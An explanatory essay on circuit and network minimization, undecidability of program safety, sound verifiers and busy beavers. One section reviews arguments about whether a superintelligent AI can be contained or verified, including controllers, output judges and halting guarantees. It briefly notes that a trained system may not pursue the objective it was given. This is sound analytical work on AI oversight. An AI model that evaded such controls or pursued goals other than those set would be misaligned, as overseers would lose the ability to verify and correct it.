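The shortest routine is also not necessarily the fastest. Neri measured a slightly longer routine that ran about 6 per cent faster than AlphaDev's, although it was slower than AlphaDev's in Ullrich and Hack's stand-alone test. Ullrich and Hack's own eleven-instruction routines took from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds on that test.

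### How fast the cost grows

Minimality can be proved quickly for deterministic finite automata, a useful kind of program, at any realistic size. A deterministic finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. An algorithm minimizes the automaton by merging any two states that give the same result on every possible remaining input, and this takes little more time than reading the automaton's description.

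For example, an automaton can recognize binary multiples of three by reading each number from left to right and tracking the remainder after division by three, which takes three states. If the number ends here, the automaton must accept remainder 0 and reject remainders 1 and 2, so remainder 0 needs a different state from the other two. If the number ends after one more digit, a 1, remainder 1 becomes 0 and remainder 2 stays 2, so those two also need different states. Three states is therefore the minimum. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing them.

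Logical formulas are much harder to minimize. A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds at most one other (the XOR circuit above is not a formula, because gate `a` feeds two). The minimization problem is to decide whether *there is* a formula with at most k occurrences of variables that agrees with the given one on *every* input. Problems with this "there is" followed by "every" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while NP problems, at the first level, have only the "there is". Unlike the arithmetical hierarchy of the previous section, this one contains only decidable problems, because every search in it is bounded.

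A problem is complete for a level if it belongs there and every other problem at that level translates into it efficiently. Whether formula minimization is complete for the second level was already listed as an open problem in 1979. Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, presents a proof, obtained with Christopher Umans, that it is, but the translation has to query the minimizer several times. It starts from the problem of deciding, given several conditions that together cover every case, whether some k of them already do. The proof builds a formula whose smallest equivalent must contain an auxiliary formula plus one variable for each condition chosen. The total size to test for therefore depends on the minimum size of the auxiliary formula, which the translation finds by querying the minimizer.

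Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions*, removes the extra questions. The proof gives the variables that stand for conditions so much weight that the unknown part of the formula's size is less than the weight of a single such variable, so the threshold can be written down in advance. Jaakkola credits an AI system, GPT-Sol-6.1, with discovering the proof. The proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, so readers have to check it themselves.

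Buchfuhrer points out that, because the problem is complete, no fast algorithm can minimize every formula unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect. This holds even if the algorithm can use a device that answers NP questions, such as those a SAT solver handles. Chip designers still routinely use heuristics to shrink fairly large circuits, without proving that the results are the smallest possible.

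Minimizing general circuits, where a gate may feed several others, also belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Buchfuhrer says that this problem should be complete for that level, but his proofs cover only formulas. Restricting the gates sometimes makes minimization easier. A formula built only from XOR is easy to minimize because two occurrences of the same variable cancel. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2011) shows that for any choice of connectives, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or at least as hard as checking that a formula is true on every input, and that the same holds for circuits.

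Now suppose we are given the function's complete truth table. Checking a candidate on every input is then fast relative to the size of the table, which already lists every input. This version, the minimum circuit size problem, is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete. Kabanets and Cai (2000), in *Circuit minimization problem*, argued that it is unlikely to have a fast algorithm, and that proving it NP-complete would imply lower bounds on circuit size that seem out of reach.

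The question was still open in 2026, after nearly fifty years, according to Carmosino, Dang and Jackman in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*. They list variants known to be NP-hard, including the one for functions with several outputs and, under randomized translations, the one for tables with some entries left blank. Rahul Ilango had earlier proved, in 2020, that the variant with blanks is hard if SAT takes exponential time. Carmosino and colleagues examine whether his proof, which is built around the OR function, could be extended to complete tables by using XOR instead. The smallest circuits for XOR are known exactly (3(n − 1) AND and OR gates for n inputs, if NOT gates are free), but the extension fails because the resulting problem is easy. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) gives a hardness result for another variant, circuits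 without NOT gates, also assuming that SAT takes exponential time.

Lower bounds are scarce here for much the same reason as for strings. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions of n inputs need on the order of 2<sup>n</sup>/n gates. Yet the best lower bound that Carmosino and colleagues report for a specific function in NP is about 5n, for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which the NOT gates are not counted.

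### Learned programs

The network for absolute value in the first section, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), has two hidden neurons, and it is easy to prove that one is too few. With a single hidden neuron, the output is constant on one side of the point where the neuron switches on, but the absolute value is not constant on any interval. If the input also connects directly to the output, one neuron is enough, since 2 max(0, x) − x gives the same function. The size of the smallest network therefore depends on which connections are allowed, just as the size of the smallest program depends on the programming language.

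An algorithm can decide whether two networks built from ReLU neurons are equivalent. Each neuron is either off or on, and for a fixed pattern of off and on the whole network is linear. There are finitely many patterns, so linear programming can compare the two networks on each one. Proving that a network is minimal also requires ruling out every smaller network, and these can't be checked one by one because real-valued weights give infinitely many networks of the same shape. Alfred Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers can still decide, in principle, whether some choice of weights makes a smaller network agree with a larger one everywhere, but it is far too slow for all but very small networks.

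Hardness results limit faster methods even for small networks. In *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Lee (2026) proves that finding the fewest hidden neurons needed to approximate a target network within a given tolerance is NP-hard, even with one input and one output. The proof encodes a logical formula in the target network so that the approximation needs at least three hidden neurons if the formula has a solution and none otherwise. Deciding whether all the hidden neurons can be removed is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

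*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies whether a given collection of weights can be arranged into a network that matches a given logic circuit on every input. This problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even with only four neurons. If the target is a ReLU network and the candidate must match it on all real inputs, the problem falls into a lower complexity class for any fixed limit on the number of neurons, because a manageable set of test inputs is enough to distinguish any two candidates that compute different functions.

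To explain a trained network, researchers often look for a "circuit" in another sense, a small part of the network that still produces some behaviour when they switch off the rest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed the computational complexity of this task in 2025, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated methods with provable guarantees. Even checking a proposed circuit can be hard. Suppose one neuron affects the output only when the input solves a logical formula. Removing that neuron never changes the output if and only if the formula has no solution, so a general method for checking removals would also have to recognise unsolvable formulas.

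*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a similar result for removing inputs and gives an example in which test data understates how many inputs are needed. A digit classifier reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 held-out images, but fifteen are needed to do so on all 4<sup>16</sup> possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could prove this by comparing the regions of inputs that its branches define, without running every input.

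Two inputs that differ only in one block and get different answers prove that the block is necessary. When every combination of values can occur, the necessary blocks together are also sufficient, so there is exactly one smallest set. If some combinations never occur, two blocks may carry the same information, so the necessary blocks may not be sufficient and there may be several smallest sets. Deciding whether a sufficient set exists within a given size limit then becomes complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

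The parts inside a network can duplicate each other in the same way. Suppose a behaviour survives if either part A remains or parts B and C both do. Someone who removes A first can then remove neither B nor C, and so correctly proves that every remaining part is necessary. But the remaining circuit is twice the size of the smallest one, which contains only A.

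## Can an algorithm decide whether any given program is safe?

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe, even if "safe" means only that the program never deletes a file. Such an algorithm could also be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible according to a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. There are still many ways to establish that a particular program is safe.

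### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, given a program and an input, whether the program would eventually stop on that input or run forever. Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always gives the right answer. Then it is easy to write another program:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
```

This program, `contrary`, takes the text of a program p and uses `halts` to check whether p would stop when given its own text as input. If `halts` returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever, and otherwise it stops. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what `halts` returned, so either answer is wrong and no such function can exist.

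The argument gives a counterexample for each checker, but it doesn't produce a single program that every checker gets wrong. A given counterexample may be easy for a person to understand. Suppose a checker runs a program for a million steps and returns "no" if it hasn't stopped by then. The matching `contrary`, run on its own text, first calls the checker, which simulates `contrary` for a million steps. The simulated copy also starts by calling the checker, and it can't finish that call in a million steps. So the checker returns "no", and `contrary` stops. The checker was wrong, but we have just proved that this program halts.

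### From halting to safety

Given any program p and input x, we can write a program that runs p and then does the forbidden thing:

```
def q():
    run_isolated(p, x)
    delete_all_files()
```

Here `run_isolated` executes p in an interpreter that ignores any attempt to access files, because p might otherwise delete files itself and then run forever. This means q deletes files if and only if p halts on x, so an algorithm that could decide whether q is safe would also decide whether p halts on x. The algorithm only needs to read q, so it doesn't matter that running q might be dangerous or take forever.

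For example, p might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Then q is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A checker that worked for all programs would have to settle every conjecture that a search for a counterexample could refute.

Confirming that a program is unsafe is easier than confirming that it is safe. If a program deletes files, simulating it will eventually reveal this, but if it is safe, the simulation may go on forever. An algorithm can therefore list all unsafe programs by simulating every program on every input in parallel. No algorithm can list all the safe programs and nothing else. If one could, we could run both algorithms and wait to see which list a given program appeared on, which would decide whether any program is safe, and no algorithm can do that.

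### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Let S be a set of computable functions, which may be undefined on inputs where the program never stops. Suppose at least one program computes a function in S and at least one does not. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes is in S.

The proof resembles the one for safety. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere is outside S (if it is inside, the same argument works for the functions outside S). Let g be a program whose function is in S. Given p and x, we can write a program that, on any input y, first runs p on x and then returns g(y). If p halts on x, this program computes the same function as g, so its function is in S. If p doesn't halt on x, the program never returns anything, so its function is undefined everywhere and therefore outside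 S. An algorithm that decided whether a program's function is in S would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem covers *semantic properties*, which depend on what a program computes and not on how its text is written. "Returns 0 on every input" is semantic. "Never deletes a file" is semantic only if we count the program's actions as part of its output. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's description, such as having at most 100 states, an example from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). It also doesn't cover whether a program runs for more than a thousand steps on input 0, which anyone can check by running it for that long.

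A property of a program's text may be enough to guarantee safety. For example, a program will never delete a file if it contains no command that can change the disk and no means of constructing one. A checker can establish this by reading the program, but it will also reject harmless programs in which such a command appears only on lines that never run.

The theorem also leaves open whether a particular program is safe, and it doesn't apply to machines with a fixed amount of memory. A deterministic machine with M bits of memory and no further input has only 2<sup>M</sup> possible states. Within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, and if it returns, it will repeat the same cycle forever. Running it for 2<sup>M</sup> steps therefore shows everything it will ever do.

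### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

A verifier can be sound and always finish if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The price is that it will fail to certify some harmless programs, such as this one, where x is a whole number:

```
def f(x):
    y = x*x + x
    if y % 2 == 1:
        delete_all_files()
```

The program deletes files only if y is odd. But y equals x(x + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so y is always even.

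Suppose an analyser records only whether each variable is even, odd or unknown. It starts with x unknown, so x*x and the sum are also unknown. The analyser can't rule out an odd y, so it rejects the program. A slightly better analyser would check even and odd x separately. Both terms are even when x is even and odd when x is odd, so the sum is always even and the analyser accepts f.

Better analysers accept more harmless programs, but no sound analyser that always finishes accepts them all. The proof uses an adversarial program similar to the one constructed in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) to defeat any proposed verifier. The program runs the analyser on the program's own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem lets it obtain. It deletes all files if the verdict is "safe" and otherwise stops. A sound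 analyser can't return "safe", because the program would then delete files. So the analyser doesn't certify the program, which then stops without doing any harm.

Anyone who knows that the analyser is sound can conclude from this argument that the program is harmless. They could add the program to a list of exceptions, but the extended analyser is also sound and has its own counterexample. Every such analyser therefore rejects infinitely many harmless programs.

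### Restricted languages

Another option is to accept only programs written in a language that makes checking easier. For example, the language might require every loop to have a fixed number of repetitions before the loop starts, so that every program halts.

If every program in a language halts and an algorithm can list the programs, the language must leave out some function that a general-purpose language can compute. One such function takes a number n, runs the n-th program on n, and adds 1 to the result. This computation always halts because the n-th program does. But its result at n differs from the n-th program's, so no program in the restricted language computes the function. The loss is small in practice, because the restricted language can still allow a loop of up to 10<sup>18</sup> repetitions, which could run for over thirty years at a billion repetitions a second.

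Safety can be undecidable even when every program is guaranteed to halt. For any program p, the restricted language can express a function that, on input n, runs p for n steps and returns 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This function halts on every input, but it returns 1 for some n if and only if p halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every program in the language, whether it ever returns 1. Although each run is finite, there are infinitely many inputs to check.

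Type checkers apply a different kind of restriction, rejecting any program whose text would allow, say, a function that expects a number to receive a word. Like the search for disk commands, type checking rejects some programs in which the offending line never runs, but it always gives an answer.

### Programs that come with a proof

Whoever writes a program can also supply a formal proof that it is safe, and the recipient can run that proof through a proof checker. The recipient then doesn't have to find a proof, and undecidability doesn't prevent checking one. For the program f above, the proof consists of the two cases for even and odd x.

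Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI system under such a rule could not take a safe action if the proof exceeded the permitted complexity. An argument related to Gödel's also shows that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory. These limits may matter little when an AI system writes the program, because it can choose which program to write. If it can't prove that its first sorting routine is correct, it can try another.

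### Can a superintelligence be contained?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the reduction from halting to AI. They imagine an algorithm that decides whether running a program R on an input D would harm humans, and a controller that lets R run if and only if it would not. Their test program first runs an arbitrary Turing machine, which has no contact with the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms humans. The program therefore causes harm if and only if the Turing machine halts so, as with deleting files, no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether harm will result.

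This result is about all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system must be able to simulate any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world.

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that engineers need to verify only the program they are building. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER added that engineers could design an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines, but granted that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

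Alfonseca and colleagues considered verifying restricted classes of programs but rejected the idea. They argue that a superintelligence would need a general-purpose programming language and a detailed view of the world to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

I think CSER's conclusion holds even if the system can simulate any program.

An interpreter can run any program it receives even if its instructions can only do arithmetic and print text. Someone can prove that it never deletes a file by checking those instructions one by one. The proof covers every program the interpreter will ever run, whether or not the program halts, and it requires no simulation. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues relies on the same kind of confinement, since it works only if an arbitrary Turing machine can run without hurting anyone. But the proof covers only the stated property. Printed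 text could still persuade a person to delete the files, and Alfonseca and colleagues rightly warn that any channel of communication carries such a risk.

Their definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the controller to let R run whenever R is harmless. A controller that blocked everything would prevent all harm from R and still fail the definition. The theorem rules out a controller that never allows a harmful program or blocks a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a sound verifier can make all its errors by blocking harmless programs, so the rate at which it allows harmful ones, which matters most for safety, can be zero if harm is defined by the specification.

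The paper illustrates the difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting among those with a given number of states. It reports that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024, with a proof checked in Coq. The general problem remains undecidable, but there are only finitely many machines with any fixed number of states, and the collaboration settled all those with five.

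*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. It is true that no general method can settle certain questions about such a system. But the interpreter above is as expressive as a program can be, and we can predict that it will never delete a file.

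### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and recommend building systems from components already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They made the same case earlier in a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They assume that human preferences are available as a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false.

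Their first example is a feed-forward neural network, which always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. If the input has L bits, the question is decidable, because one can run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and apply the judge to each output. This is infeasible in practice. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with one byte per pixel has 6,272 bits, so the network would have to be run on 2<sup>6272</sup> inputs, a number with 1,889 digits.

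Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it is produced and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. The safety proof takes one line, since every output has either passed the judge or is an approved substitute. The proof requires that the judge always halts and that an approved substitute exists for every input. It doesn't depend on how the network works, so the safety guarantee depends entirely on the judge, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

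Agents complicate this because they run a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that guarantees the agent halts after a fixed number of steps. But a judge that examines one output at a time might approve ten commands that are harmful only in combination, so it would have to assess the whole sequence.

They also propose giving the system a utility U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. Unlike an external counter, it works only if the system maximises U, and whether a trained system pursues the objective it was given is the problem they set out to solve.

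Melo and colleagues claim that once halting is guaranteed, other non-trivial properties become decidable too. This is true if inputs have a fixed size, as in their network example, but the function above that runs p for n steps is a counterexample if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Halting isn't necessary for a safety proof either. A program that prints "ok" forever clearly never deletes a file. One can prove that a more complicated endless loop is safe by showing that it starts in a safe condition and that each pass preserves that condition.

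A decidable system is not necessarily aligned, because a system that always halts may still fail the alignment check.

### Does the problem return for finite machines?

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting systems only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The objection rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about finite structures. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the relation "is connected to". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. (First-order logic can speak of "every object" and "some object", but not of every set of objects.)

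The proof again uses halting. For any program p, a logical sentence can describe a complete run of p, from its starting state to its halt. The objects stand for times and memory cells, and the relations record what each cell contains at each time. If p halts, some finite structure satisfies the sentence. If p runs forever, no finite structure does, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. A list of all sentences true in every finite structure would therefore identify every program that never halts.

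Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but acknowledges in the same corollary that exhaustive search can decide it for any one fixed finite structure. Exhaustive search can also cover all machines up to a given size, since there are only finitely many of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore applies only when the size has no upper limit.

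According to Gumbau Mezquita, the guarantee has to be universal because a self-modifying AI could turn into some other finite configuration. (A separate theorem in the paper concerns self-modification directly.) But if a machine keeps its program in its own memory, rewriting the program is a change of state. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2<sup>M</sup> states, which include every program it could write for itself there. The number of configurations is unlimited only if the system can acquire hardware without limit.

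Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures, but particular sentences may still have proofs. For example, an ordinary proof that a sorting routine works on lists of every length covers infinitely many finite cases.

The stronger objection concerns computing time. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking even one finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time method can handle every case. (Gumbau Mezquita also rules out all sub-exponential methods, but this doesn't follow, because a running time such as n<sup>log n</sup> is neither polynomial nor exponential.) Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the hardness result that no verifier can be sound, complete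 and fast. This trilemma is compatible with all the remedies above, since each gives up completeness.

Hardness results of this kind describe how the computation required grows as problems get larger, so they imply little about any single problem. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions on the ordinary board. Examining them all at a billion positions a second would take about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> years. This estimate applies to one very large search and would hold whether or not P equals PSPACE.

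Melo and colleagues distinguish problems that can be solved in practice from those that can be solved only in principle by comparing 2<sup>80</sup> with 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, the number of states of a machine with a million bits of memory. A computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need two weeks for 2<sup>80</sup> steps. The number 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> has 301,030 digits, so no computer will ever count that far, although the problem is decidable.

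A proof can sometimes avoid going through the states one by one. Suppose the million-bit machine starts at 0 and keeps adding 2, wrapping round to 0 at the end of its range. It passes through 2<sup>999,999</sup> states, and none is odd, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number and the wrap leads back to 0.

No method can find such a shortcut for every program, because Turing's argument has a finite version. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program stops within T steps, and never needed more than T/2 steps itself. A program could run this checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the prediction was that it would stop within T steps, it would loop forever. If the prediction was that it wouldn't, it would stop right away, which for large T is within the limit. The checker would be wrong either way, so a checker that must handle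 every program can't be much faster than running the program. Melo and colleagues remark that verifying a finite computer takes a much larger one. That may be true for a verifier that must handle anything the computer might run, but the proof about even numbers fits in a sentence.

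## Are there safe programs whose safety cannot be proved?

For every sound formal theory, there are infinitely many safe programs that the theory cannot prove safe. These programs vary with the theory, and a stronger theory will prove some of them safe, so every safe program can be proved safe in some theory.

It follows from the previous section that a sound theory cannot prove the safety of every safe program. A computer can list the theory's proofs by brute force and pick out the theorems of the form "program p never deletes a file". Because the theory is sound, every program in those theorems is safe. But no algorithm can list all the safe programs and nothing else, so the theory must miss some. It must miss infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, someone could complete the list by adding them by hand.

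The argument for halting is more direct. Suppose a sound theory proved every true statement of the form "p never halts". We could then run any program p while searching through the theory's proofs. Either p would stop or we would find a proof that it never stops, so we could always determine whether a program halts, which Turing showed is impossible. Some program therefore runs forever without the theory being able to prove it. Because the theory is sound, it can't prove that this program halts either.

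So the theory can neither prove nor disprove that the program halts, as we would expect from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel proved his theorem before the halting problem was formulated, by constructing a sentence that in effect means "this sentence cannot be proved". Kirst and Hermes (2021) instead used the halting problem to formalise incompleteness in the proof checker Coq, and they describe proofs based on Gödel's sentences as notoriously hard to mechanise.

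### A program that searches for its own safety proof

The argument so far doesn't identify any of the missing programs. To write one, we can adapt the adversarial program from the previous section so that it searches for a proof instead of running an analyser:

```
def u():
    for proof in all_proofs():
        if proof.shows("u never deletes a file"):
            delete_all_files()
```

Here `all_proofs` lists the proofs of some sound theory T. If T proved that u never deletes a file, u would find the proof and delete all the files, making the theorem false. Since T is sound, it contains no such proof, so u searches forever and never deletes anything. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives the same argument for a machine that stops if it finds a proof that it never stops.

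This argument that u is safe isn't a proof in T, because it assumes that T is sound. Adding that assumption to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory that can prove u is safe, but can't prove the same of the version of u that searches the stronger theory's proofs.

Nobody would want to run u, which leaves open whether unprovable safety also occurs in programs that are neither large nor contrived. Research on very small programs gives some idea of how large a program must be for its safety to be unprovable.

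### Busy beavers

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, here only 0 and 1. It has a fixed number of states, and for each combination of state and symbol, an instruction either halts the machine or specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The busy beaver value S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. Anyone who knows S(n) can determine whether an n-state machine halts from that starting tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine that is still running after that will never halt. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because it would make this test possible for all machines and so solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

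The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. The Busy Beaver Challenge has now done so, with the Coq proof that Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. (This is Justin Blanchard, who did not write the Frama-C guide.)

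There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The proof fills in a machine's instructions only when a run first needs them, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine. The ones that halt are easy to run to the end. For most of the others, algorithms found a proof that the machine never halts, much like the earlier proof about adding 2 to an even number. Each proof gives a set of situations that the machine cannot leave. The set includes every situation the machine reaches and none in which it halts.

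Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One, Skelet #1, settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, which would take about 10<sup>35</sup> years at a billion steps a second. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long, although 44 bits are enough to specify any five-state machine.

With so many cases, it matters whether a person or a program checks them. When Brady proved the value for four states in 1983, he checked the last machines by reading long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The Coq proof does not rely on human inspection of this kind. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proofs for all but two machines into Lean, another proof checker, and the remaining two were translated by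 25 July.

With six states, it is no longer practical to run the machines that halt until they stop. The current record-holder halts after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Some other six-state machines are simple to describe, but nobody knows whether they halt. One called Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turned up like heads and tails, this would almost certainly never happen. But the sequence isn't random, and in 2025 nobody had a proof either way.

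BusyBeaverWiki attributes a clear rise in solved six-state machines in September 2026 largely to AI solvers. A Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), describes a Gemini-based system from Google DeepMind and Cambridge University that studied 11 six-state machines with no documented analysis. The system guessed rules that compress many steps of a machine's run into one calculation, then proved the rules in Lean. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines halts. So even a complete, proved description of what a program does at each stage may not be enough to determine whether it will ever do a particular thing.

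### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Nobody has shown that it is impossible to prove whether Antihydra halts. Results of that kind do exist for somewhat larger machines. They concern what can be proved from ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all their proofs.

The usual example is a machine that lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Adding the axiom of choice, another standard axiom, doesn't change what can be proved about whether a machine runs forever.

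The construction is hard to fit into few states. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a machine with 7,910 states in 2016, though it relied on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had a machine with 432 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records four more reductions between 11 and 21 October 2026, two of them made with ChatGPT's help. The smallest machine now has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it and formalised the result with Claude in Rocq (formerly Coq).

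A machine with 215 states has 430 instructions, which take about 4,200 bits, or half a kilobyte, to write down. Suppose we add a command that deletes all files when the machine halts. If ZF is consistent, this very short program is safe, but ZF cannot prove that it is.

ZF can prove the value of S(5), since the Coq proof uses no methods beyond those of ZF. So the smallest number of states at which ZF cannot determine the busy beaver value is between 6 and 215, inclusive. Aaronson at first conjectured that this number is at most 20, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he suggested that it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9. These are guesses, based partly on how fast the known values grow.

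The 215-state machine is less troubling than it may seem. Someone who accepts a ZF proof as a certificate that a program is safe already assumes that ZF is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove every program safe. That assumption implies that the 215-state machine never halts, so the user has as much reason to believe it is safe as any program certified by ZF. Antihydra's safety is in real doubt, even though a proof may well exist.

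Stronger axioms settle whether this machine halts, but they don't do so for every machine. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 493-state machine. Even a much stronger theory, which assumes that certain extremely large infinite sets exist, does not decide whether it halts.

### Short programs with very long proofs

A proof may exist and still be far too long to use. *Long and short proofs* notes a trivial reason why some proofs must be long. A theory has only finitely many proofs up to any given length, so if it has infinitely many theorems, most of them need longer proofs. It matters more for certification that even a short program can need an extremely long proof.

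We can get an example by giving u a limit:

```
def r():
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length=10**100):
        if proof.shows("r never deletes a file"):
            delete_all_files()
```

If T had a proof of at most 10<sup>100</sup> characters that r never deletes a file, r would find it and delete files, so T would be unsound. Therefore no such proof exists, and r stops without deleting anything. But the search is finite this time, so writing out the whole unsuccessful search gives a proof in T that r is safe. Every such proof has more than 10<sup>100</sup> characters, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

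Again, the argument takes only a few lines if we assume that T is sound. Adding that assumption as an axiom would shorten the proof from over 10<sup>100</sup> characters to perhaps a page or two. Logicians call this proof speed-up. *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (1989) defines one theory as speedable over another if no computable function limits how much longer the other theory's shortest proofs can be.

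The program r does nothing, so anyone who wants a proof of safety could replace it with the one-line program `pass`, which has the same effect and is obviously safe. A stronger result shows that rewriting a program doesn't always make its safety provable.

Consider programs that take a whole number and return a whole number. Suppose a buyer will accept a program only if it is bundled with a proof, in some sound theory, that it halts on every input. The size of a bundle is the combined length of the program and the proof. For any number n and computable function f, we can write a program d that does the following on input k.

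1. It lists every bundle of at most f(n) bits, by generating all texts up to that length and running the proof checker on each.
2. If there is a k-th bundle on the list, d runs that bundle's program on k and returns the result plus 1.
3. If the list has fewer than k bundles, d returns 0.

The program d always halts, because the list is finite and every program on it halts. It computes a different function from every program on the list, because its output differs from the first program's on input 1, from the second's on input 2, and so on. Every bundle that computes the same function as d must therefore be larger than f(n) bits.

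Yet d is short. It contains the proof checker, the axioms and a way to compute f, none of which depend on n, plus n itself, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits. Suppose the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, n is a million and f(n) is n². Then d has about 10,020 bits, a little over a kilobyte, while every bundle for the same job has more than a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. If f(n) were 2<sup>n</sup> instead, d would be about the same length, but the smallest bundle would have more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> bits, a number with 301,030 digits.

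One can build such a bundle by copying all the programs on the list into a new program that chooses between them according to k. Their proofs can be combined into a proof that the new program halts, so the theory can certify it, though the program would be extremely large.

Here the simplest program is different from the provably safest one. The shortest program takes up about a kilobyte at most, but a buyer who also wants a proof that the program always returns an answer has to accept a long program, a long proof, or both. The same trade-off appears in restricted languages in which every program halts, because writing a program in such a language is a kind of proof that it halts. Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that, for any computable factor, some function's shortest program in such a language is longer than its shortest program in a general-purpose language by at least that factor.

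For some other safety properties, a program can be made provably safe with little overhead. Suppose p never deletes a file but no proof of this is available. Inside an interpreter that refuses to delete files, p behaves as before, and a short proof about the interpreter is enough to establish safety, as in the previous section. Even u becomes provably safe this way. The interpreter adds its own length and some running time.

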